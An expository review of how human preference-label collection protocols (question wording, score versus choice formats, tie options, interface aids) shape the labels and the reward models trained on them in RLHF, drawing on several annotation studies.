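# Does guided feedback collection change the preferences a reward model learns?

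## How do human judgments become a reward model, and what does it mean to guide them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to behave in ways people prefer when nobody can write down a rule for that behaviour. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. People called annotators look at the model's outputs and record which they prefer. Each record is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any output, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that score well.

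Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The last step usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model overrates some outputs and optimisation will push the language model towards them. Most labels are comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

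Annotators answer a question on a screen, often after reading pages of instructions, and never interact with the reward model itself. If the question's wording, its presentation or the instructions change the labels, they may also change the reward model's scores and, through those scores, the behaviour of the finished model.

### The place of human labels in 2026

Human preference labels are now one of several kinds of data used in post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. When a program can check the answers, developers have good reason to skip annotators. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every prompt in the reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous automatic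 test, so the team never needed a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal.

No program can check whether a reply is tactful. For such tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision: preference labels and rubrics (written criteria for grading an answer). In practice, people combine them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for grading research reports. Its main training signal was human preferences, supplemented by an AI judge's assessments of rubric quality. Outside text, one training stage of *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, used 9,136 difficult pairs labelled by people.

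The largest labs disclose less. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", but gives no further detail. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all indicated that they use or used RLHF, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the exact techniques are difficult to pin down. Labs also use AI feedback, which means labels from another model instead of a person. The preference-data chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown.

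Teams also reuse existing labels and reward models. The reward models in *RRC* (2026) learned from HelpSteer3, a public set of 40,500 human preference examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used no new human labels for its reward model and ran RLHF against an existing open one. A team that reuses either labels or a reward model inherits whatever effects the original collection process had on the labels, usually without being able to inspect them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

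### One comparison, from screen to update

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The label marks the second answer as preferred.

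The reward model is typically a language model with its final output layer removed and a small new layer in its place, which turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and answer into a single number. It scores the two answers separately. Call the scores r(A) and r(B), and the difference between them d = r(A) − r(B). To compare the scores with a label, training needs a preference model, an assumed formula that links rewards to the probability of each label. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

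P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50% at d = 0, 80% at d = 1.39 and 90% at d = 2.20. So if answer A scores 1.39 points above answer B, the model predicts that four people in five will choose A. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score on its own does not measure how good an answer is.

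Training then penalises the reward model according to how improbable it made the label that actually arrived. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Writing P for the predicted chance that A wins, it is

loss = −[m ln P + (1 − m) ln(1 − P)]

where m is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. Some researchers, among them Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, record a tie as 0.5. Suppose the scores already differ by 1.39 in favour of A. A label for A costs 0.22. A label for B costs 1.61, about seven times as much, and produces a correspondingly larger correction to the weights.

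Each label pulls on the score difference, d, by an amount equal to the gap between the label and the model's prediction. If the model predicts an 80% chance that an annotator will choose A, a choice of A pulls d upward by 0.2 and a choice of B pulls it downward by 0.8. When 80 out of 100 people choose A, the upward and downward pulls each total 16 and cancel out. A model fitted only to this pair therefore settles at a score difference of 1.39. That number restates how the labels split and contains no independent information about which answer is better.

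In practice a pair may get only one label, and the model has to generalise across thousands of pairs. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. So a label carries information only about features on which the answers differ. The two South African answers differ in correctness, length and caution, and the reward model cannot determine from a single label in favour of the second which of these differences led to it. Separating the features takes other pairs, such as a long wrong answer against a short right one. If annotators favour length or caution in those pairs as well, the model will learn to reward it.

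### What a person values, what they record, what the model infers

A person's values or tastes, the labels they give, and the reward a model learns are three different things. No one else can observe the first directly, and the model infers its reward from many labels, usually from many people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build their work on this distinction. They say they aim to leave people's underlying reward unchanged and change only how people use it when they choose. The same person, wanting the same things, might judge a stretch of driving by the points it collected or by the quality of the decisions in it, and the two rules can favour different drives.

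Guidance can change what annotators value, or only how they label. Suppose an annotator likes breezy medical advice. A training session with a doctor might persuade them that overconfident advice is dangerous, and the new view may last long after the job ends. Or the instructions might require annotators to favour the careful answer, and the annotator might comply while still preferring the breezy one. Either way, the dataset records the same label. Guidance affects the inferred reward only through these labels, so the reward model learns the same thing whether the annotator was persuaded or just followed the instructions.

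People can also label against their own judgment without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators sometimes did this to instil a norm in a learning system they believed their responses would shape. This is one reason not to assume that a "preference label" records what the annotator prefers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, are similarly cautious about the reward model, which they treat as a target for optimisation that need not accurately represent human values.

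### The parts of a collection protocol

A collection protocol is the whole procedure for getting a label from an annotator. The examples below all come from one imaginary project, in which annotators compare a chatbot's answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Outputs shown | One answer of 40 words and one of 200, both from the same model |
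| Screen | The answers stand side by side, and a "show more" link hides everything past the tenth line |
| Question | "Which answer would you rather receive?" |
| Answer format | Four buttons, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with none for a tie |
| Instructions | "Treat a wrong dose as worse than a rude tone." |
| Worked examples | A solved pair in which the answer that recommends asking a pharmacist wins, with a sentence of explanation |
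| Training | Ten practice pairs with feedback after each, and a pass mark of eight |
| Live help | A nurse on a chat line explains drug interactions to annotators who ask |

Real protocols combine these parts, sometimes in a few lines. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people saw a description of an app screen and two designs for it side by side, then chose between them on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The instructions told them to attend to layout, colour and style, to ignore placeholder text and images that had failed to load, and to treat a flawed screen as a starting point they would have to fix. In a follow-up, they saw their earlier choice again, gave their reasons in two or three sentences, and could change their choice.

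Training often discards some of the detail in annotators' ratings. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and, in some early language-model work, eight-point scales without one, and notes that training commonly reduces such ratings to which output won. Meta used preference strength as a margin in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A protocol can therefore collect fine distinctions but affect the reward model only through which output the annotator preferred.

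### Guided collection, and why nothing is unguided

Guided collection deliberately steers how annotators judge, through interface aids, instructions, worked examples, training or facilitation. The dosage rule in the table is guidance. The "show more" link could easily reduce the longer answer's votes, but it probably is not guidance if a designer added it to save space. The difference is the designer's intention, which is not recorded in the labels.

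The closest thing to an unguided protocol is perhaps two answers with a button under each and no instructions. Even then, someone has chosen the answers and decided which goes on the left, and the annotator has to guess what a click is supposed to mean. Commercial collection involves far more guidance. Lambert describes the buyer and the data vendor agreeing on intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities before the work starts. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that the resulting preferences are not free-form, because raters learn in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour. It classes RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation.

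So guided labels cannot be compared with natural ones. An experimenter can instead randomly assign annotators to different protocols, called arms, and see whether the labels differ. The arm with less guidance is a baseline, but its labels are not necessarily closer to what people really think. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe, however, that work on language models rests on the strong assumption that either the interface does not matter or someone has already designed it well enough to draw out stable preferences. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science and says the effect of subtle changes in it is not well studied.

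### Noise, shift and agreement

Labels from two protocols can differ in noise, meaning errors unrelated to any feature of the outputs, or by a systematic shift towards outputs with a particular feature, such as length or caution. The two have very different effects on a reward model.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each with a cautious answer and a blunt one, annotators favour each kind about half the time. If tired annotators press the wrong button on 50 pairs, around 25 of the slips help the cautious answer and 25 help the blunt one, so the totals barely move. If rested annotators are instead told "when in doubt, prefer the safer answer", the instruction might also change 50 labels, but all of them towards caution. Only this second set of changes gives the reward model a consistent preference to learn. The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since the safer answer may well have been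 the better one.

Agreement is how often two annotators, or one annotator on two occasions, give the same label. Teams use it as a sign of quality. It falls when people press buttons at random, but it is poor at revealing shifts. The instruction about safer answers would probably raise agreement, because it gives everyone the same way to settle a doubtful case. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in which an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can be highly consistent between sessions while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

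The same habit can add noise under one protocol and cause a shift under another. Suppose annotators slightly favour whichever answer is on the left. If the software places answers at random, the habit is unrelated to what the answers contain and adds only noise. If the software always puts the newer model's answer on the left, the habit favours everything characteristic of that model, from its vocabulary to the length of its paragraphs, and the reward model can't distinguish the effect of position from a preference for those features.

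## Do annotators hold settled preferences before they are asked?

Instructions can change the labels of annotators with firm views, because annotators may simply comply. Subtler features of a protocol, such as the screen layout or the phrasing of the question, probably change labels only when the judgment itself is not fully fixed. Researchers who study opinions and decisions have described two reasons why a judgment might vary in this way.

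### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions in repeated interviews, their answers on several issues barely correlated between interviews. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this literature for an AI audience, say that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the spread of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

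In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a different situation, in which people have relevant considerations but no finished ranking. When someone asks, they form a "constructed preference" from whatever the question makes salient. The classic evidence comes from gambles that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied in 1971. If people are offered a choice between a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 (invented figures, each worth $9 on average), they tend to take the likely small win. But when asked to price each gamble, many of the same people put a higher price on the unlikely big win. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while pricing draws attention to the money. The two answers alone don't show which gamble the person really prefers.

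A looser version of this mismatch occurs with chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four models at once, scored each conversation and also ranked the four. Their favourite was the same by both measures in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Careless clicks and tied scores may explain some of the mismatches, so this is weaker evidence than the reversals with gambles, which mostly run in one direction.

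A protocol can influence both people who have no opinion and people who are constructing a preference. Someone with no opinion has no considerations to weigh, so their label can depend on any available cue, such as the position of a button, a guess about what the researcher wants, or a rule for doubtful cases. When someone is constructing a preference, the protocol affects which considerations come to mind.

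Ghafouri and colleagues consider an annotator who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts. They accept that this can be a usable weak preference, and under the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. But the 75% depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose A is more accurate, B is warmer, and every page of the task opens with a reminder about accuracy. The annotator might then choose A 90% of the time, which would double the score difference to 2.20 although their values have not changed.

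### One annotator, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both phenomena in two public datasets in which the same person had judged similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts are requests to a chatbot, so these ratings are not preferences between answers.

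To find similar items, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a numerical vector, then measured how closely the vectors aligned. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

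Both counts include reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had the same prompt and the same answer. Nearly all the rest were different answers to one prompt, and annotators are there to score different answers differently. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same threshold, has 43,933 similar pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%.

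The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the direction they expected. For example, a request for pupils' personal details was scored as more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. Li and colleagues had generated variants of each seed at graded levels of harm and kept at most two per seed, so they may well have intended some of the similar prompts to differ in harm.

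That leaves 44 cases from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but the scores still differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
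| Measurement artefact, such as inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers acknowledge that their categories are interpretations of behaviour. One of their coding questions was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so generic exchanges would be expected to count as non-attitudes, and all 18 did. The set also excludes identical repeats that received similar scores, so it can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

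A more ordinary explanation for some of these gaps is that scores depend on the other answers on the screen. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored answers from up to four models together at the start of a conversation, then two answers at a time from a single model. An annotator whose ranking of greetings never changes might give an adequate greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three charming ones. Some of the "repeats" may also have been two identical samples shown together, which would not test stability over time. Such gaps may not affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because if an annotator scores everything on one screen 20 points lower than usual, every comparison on that screen comes out the same.

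The better evidence on wording comes from the three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that the researchers judged equivalent. For these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise reactor power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

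One 100-point gap could be a slip of the hand. The averages are more informative:

| Equivalent pair | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Individuals moved about as often on the app pair as on the reactor pair, but on the app pair their movements almost cancelled out, as noise would. On the reactor pair the average fell by 15 points, which looks like a systematic shift. This may not be purely a wording effect, because a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a request to maximise power output could strike some people as an engineering question.

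### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

The result that Ghafouri and colleagues put in their abstract is that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If unstable judgments push the totals in one direction, collecting more of them won't help. The inference depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency, though, and here they did not use repeated or equivalent items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme

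inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of the person's ratings

with the random groups matched in size to the theme. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness.

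A single theme contains prompts of very different severity. One annotator might give at least 90 to anything that mentions self-harm and low scores to harmless subjects, while another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The first gets a low ratio and a high average. The second looks inconsistent and permissive, but is arguably reading more carefully. Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for someone who rates every prompt near 100, but not for someone who reacts to the topic. On the earlier test, which used a 15-point gap, even the person who rates everything near 100 looks perfectly consistent. So the correlation may partly reflect strictness about certain subjects, and there is no obvious reason to treat the stricter raters as the ones with real preferences.

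The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the simulation drew only from low-inconsistency annotators, which would be 11.3% of the 150. Another 11 flipped when it drew only from high-inconsistency annotators, and the two counts together come to 18.7%.

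There is also no comparison with a random half of the annotators, which would flip some verdicts too. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to fall at the three middle levels of harm, where a panel of five can easily reach either verdict. The flips are decent evidence that borderline verdicts depend on who is in the pool, but much weaker evidence that missing preferences are the cause. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

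### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists also test how firmly people hold a choice by secretly swapping it and seeing whether they object. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried this on preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public RLHF dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw their chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to justify choosing it. On four of these trials, each participant instead saw the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their selection.

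That made 200 swapped trials, and participants objected in only 18 of them. The other 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Wu then had language models code what the justifications referred to, with manual checks:

| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fitted the answer the person had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
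| Fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 are the clearest cases of people adopting the substitute. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The 69 are harder to interpret because these people gave reasons that suited their original choice, so they may have remembered it well and barely looked at the page. Some people also noticed the swaps without flagging them: nine who had flagged none described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

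The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because the swap came after the participant had given the label and so could not affect the comparison. No one judged the same pair twice, and Wu lists test–retest stability as future work. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they picked and still pick the same one the next day for the same reasons. The page also hid the alternative answer, while professional annotation screens often show both. Wu's separate experiments on reward models used deliberately corrupted labels, not these participants' choices.

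The experiment suggests that people are weakly attached to such choices once they have made them. This matters most for protocols that ask annotators to explain, confirm or revise a choice. Wu cites earlier work in which false feedback about a choice between faces carried over into people's later choices. If a protocol can also give false feedback by accident, for example when a helper misremembers what an annotator said, that feedback would distort the annotator's next label.

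### Which comparisons leave room for influence?

Many annotation tasks, unlike a survey about foreign policy, have an answer that almost anyone would choose, because the other gets a fact wrong or ignores half the question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that tasks with clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students independently labelled 300 pairs of answers from two language models, with ties allowed, and their agreement was close to 80%. Agreement between people doesn't show that each person's preferences are stable, but three people answering at random would agree far less.

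Studies that ask people the same question more than once suggest that the stability of their answers depends on the question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the scenarios within and across sessions. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated scenario about 6% to 20% of the time on average. Answers were most stable on the easiest scenarios, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed significantly more often on scenarios with more trade-offs, including those where four features favoured each patient.

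The closest test for chatbot answers is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had said "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the same direction as the kidney results.

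The Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to expect protocols to matter most on close calls. Suppose some feature of a protocol adds 0.5 to the difference an annotator perceives in favour of A:

| Starting difference | Chance of choosing A before | Chance after | Labels changed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (A clearly better) | 95.3% | 97.1% | about 2 |
| 0 (a toss-up) | 50.0% | 62.2% | about 12 |

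This assumes the push is equally strong in both cases. If anything, it may be stronger on the toss-up, where the annotator has less else to base a choice on.

The settled-preference view fits pairs in which one answer is plainly worse on something everybody cares about. The constructed-preference view fits pairs in which each answer has a different strength, such as an accurate answer and a kind one, or a cautious answer and a complete one. Non-attitudes are most likely when the answers hardly differ or the difference doesn't matter, as with two polite greetings.

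A controversial subject doesn't by itself put a pair in any of these groups. Someone may have held a firm view on capital punishment for decades without ever considering whether a chatbot should voice one. People's general principles may also be steadier than the way they apply them. When Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning PRISM participants the statements they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Such agreement is weak evidence of stability, because people in Wu's experiment readily went along with choices that weren't theirs.

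What annotators are asked matters as well as which answers they compare. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they later saw some of the same pairs with the order reversed. Annotators agreed with each other much more on similarity of form than on similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 against 0.329, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study did not collect preferences, but the results fit the idea that a concrete question leaves less for the annotator to construct.

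A defender of current practice could reply that individual inconsistencies disappear once a lab averages enough labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, supports that reply. It repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the average preferences from each. The reliability between halves was 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other.

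But averaging removes only noise. Within each condition, both halves of the data came through the same interface, so a systematic shift caused by that interface would appear in both and could leave the reliability just as high. Repeat tests can also miss a shift caused by the protocol if the protocol is the same both times.

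## Do the screen layout and the form of the answer change the labels?

The simplest way to compare two protocols on the same outputs is to change the form of the answer, so that some annotators score each output and others choose between two.

### Scores and choices for the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran this test on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or "equal". Both groups followed the same guidelines, which asked them to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness alongside their own judgment. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item and converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 for A and a 4 for B counted as a preference for A.

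| | Chose "equal" | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices led to the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches had a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and the winner was reversed on only 14.2% of all pairs. Scores produced more ties than choices did (40.8% against 30.9%), perhaps because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left little room to separate them.

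Different people used the two formats, so ordinary disagreement between people also contributes to the 59.4%. In the same paper, among the workers who made choices, a fourth worker matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the table above gives 63.1% agreement between the two formats. Labels from the two formats therefore match about as often as one worker's choices match those of three others who used the same format. This comparison is imperfect, because the combined judgments of three people should be steadier than one person's and so match more often. Some effect of format may well remain, but 59.4% almost certainly overstates it.

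GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged 42,000 pairs in both formats with almost all randomness turned off. Its scores and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, although only 8.9% were reversals. Disagreement between people can't explain these results. Many of the model's ties arose because the researchers recorded "equal" whenever it changed its choice after they swapped the answers' positions.

Bansal and colleagues also kept the 1-to-7 scale and changed only the screen, so that workers scored both answers side by side. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from separately scored answers on 58% of the 500 pairs. This comparison again lacks a baseline for ordinary disagreement, but it suggests that seeing a second answer may affect the labels as much as the form of the worker's response does.

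The workers' explanations give a hint of why. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, including a 30-word limit. Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer, livelier one, and one of the two called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the answers separately gave the lively one an overall 2, listing the rules it had broken, and the plain one a 4. Annotators who see a single answer can judge it only against the instructions, while those who see two can also compare the answers with each other. That would fit the constructed-preference view.

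One example can't establish a general direction, though, and the paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which people scored the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one. People also didn't favour longer answers in either format. In the human choices, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and high-scoring answers were no longer than low-scoring ones. So the study found many label changes but did not tie them to a feature that a reward model could learn to favour.

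### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues went on to train two reward models, but on GPT-3.5's labels, because they had too few human ones. One learned from 24,600 scores and the other from 46,500 comparisons. For each of 553 new requests, each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers (best-of-N). Human judges compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again using both formats. The table gives the improvement in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

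| How the human judges answered | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on it. With human judges, the model trained on choices did much better when people made choices. When people gave scores, the model trained on scores led by only 0.7 points, which is too small a gap to show that it was better.

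The pattern is clearer with a smaller reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. When GPT-3.5 scored responses, the reward model trained on scores won 47.7% of comparisons, against 42.0% for the one trained on choices. When GPT-3.5 chose between responses, the model trained on choices won 47.3%, against 43.9% for the one trained on scores. Extra training data could make one reward model better overall, but it would not easily explain why each did better under its own format. The training loss doesn't seem to explain it either, because the result held when the researchers converted the scores into choices and trained both models with the same loss.

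This is evidence that the answer format can affect the trained reward model as well as the labels. But the labels all came from GPT-3.5, a single AI labeller with consistent tendencies, and GPT-3.5 was also the judge where the effect was clearest. A crowd of people may have weaker or more varied tendencies. If the effect holds for people, a lab that trains and tests on choices will see a larger improvement than if it tested on scores.

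### The same annotators in both formats

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same annotators use both formats and trained reward models on the labels. For each prompt, three to five people scored two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and wrote a justification. They could choose a seventh option if neither answer was usable.

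Helpfulness scores and preference choices largely agreed. The difference between two answers' scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The choices mainly added finer distinctions. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Part of this consistency probably comes from the procedure, because an annotator who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 would have to contradict themselves to choose B a minute later. Wang and colleagues collected scores and choices in one sitting, which probably suppresses disagreement. Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, which inflates it. A better test would be to collect both from the same people on different days, with half giving scores first and half making choices first.

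Wang and colleagues also filtered their labels before training. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely, and dropped another 22% where the three averaged to no preference. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The remaining pairs are those on which people agreed most, so a change of format would probably affect them least.

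Reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed almost equally on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counted more heavily | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1, the best result on the public leaderboard in October 2024. Using the strength of preference as a margin, as Meta did for Llama 2, gave no improvement over using only the direction of preference.

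The reward models may have learned different preferences despite their similar accuracy. RewardBench mostly tests whether a reward model can recognise an answer that is correct, safe or clearly better. Two reward models could both score 93 and still differ in how much they favour long or cautious answers, and Wang and colleagues do not test for such differences.

*Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) randomly assigned annotators either to choose between replies to people with concerns about vaccines or to score them. Annotators agreed on 57.3% of choices but only 44.2% of scores. That gap depends partly on how many options each format offered, since people agree by chance more often when there are fewer options. The comparison covered only labels, and it doesn't show whether either format favoured a particular kind of reply.

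### Ties and forced choices

Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for differences. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying methods that learn from human feedback, also required a choice, even though some of its pairs differed only in punctuation. It instructed annotators to mark one answer in such pairs as slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same" as an option, but the team considered "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use when testing models.

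What a reward model learns from a close pair can depend heavily on how the protocol handles undecided people. Suppose that 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same 100 opinions can lead to very different results:

| Handling of the 60 undecided people | Share for A | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| They choose "equal" and training drops their labels | 75% | 1.10 |
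| They choose "equal" and training counts half a vote for each answer | 60% | 0.41 |
| They must choose, and they guess | 60% | 0.41 |
| They must choose, and all pick B because it is longer | 30% | −0.85 |

Bansal and colleagues dropped ties when they trained on choices, which exaggerates the difference between the answers. Forcing a choice does little harm if undecided annotators guess, but it can reverse the result if they share a rule for breaking ties. Wang and colleagues gave every annotator the same options, so we can't tell from their labels how common such rules are. To find out, a team could randomly assign annotators to screens with and without a tie option, then check whether longer or more cautious answers win more often on the screen without one.

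### Aids for comparing long answers

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen that breaks long answers into single claims to make them easier to compare. GPT-4 splits the text, turning a sentence about someone who "has written and directed two short films" into one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the screen shows the less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines with keyword labels connect similar claims in the two answers. Annotators can still read the full text.

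In the study, 160 people each judged five pairs with DxHF and five on a plain screen, with half using DxHF first. Participants picked the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, and DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per pair. When the researchers excluded the 22 participants who had reported complete certainty, the gain rose from 4.7 to 6.4 points among the remaining 138. These figures imply that the excluded group did about six points worse with DxHF, although a group that small could easily do so by chance.

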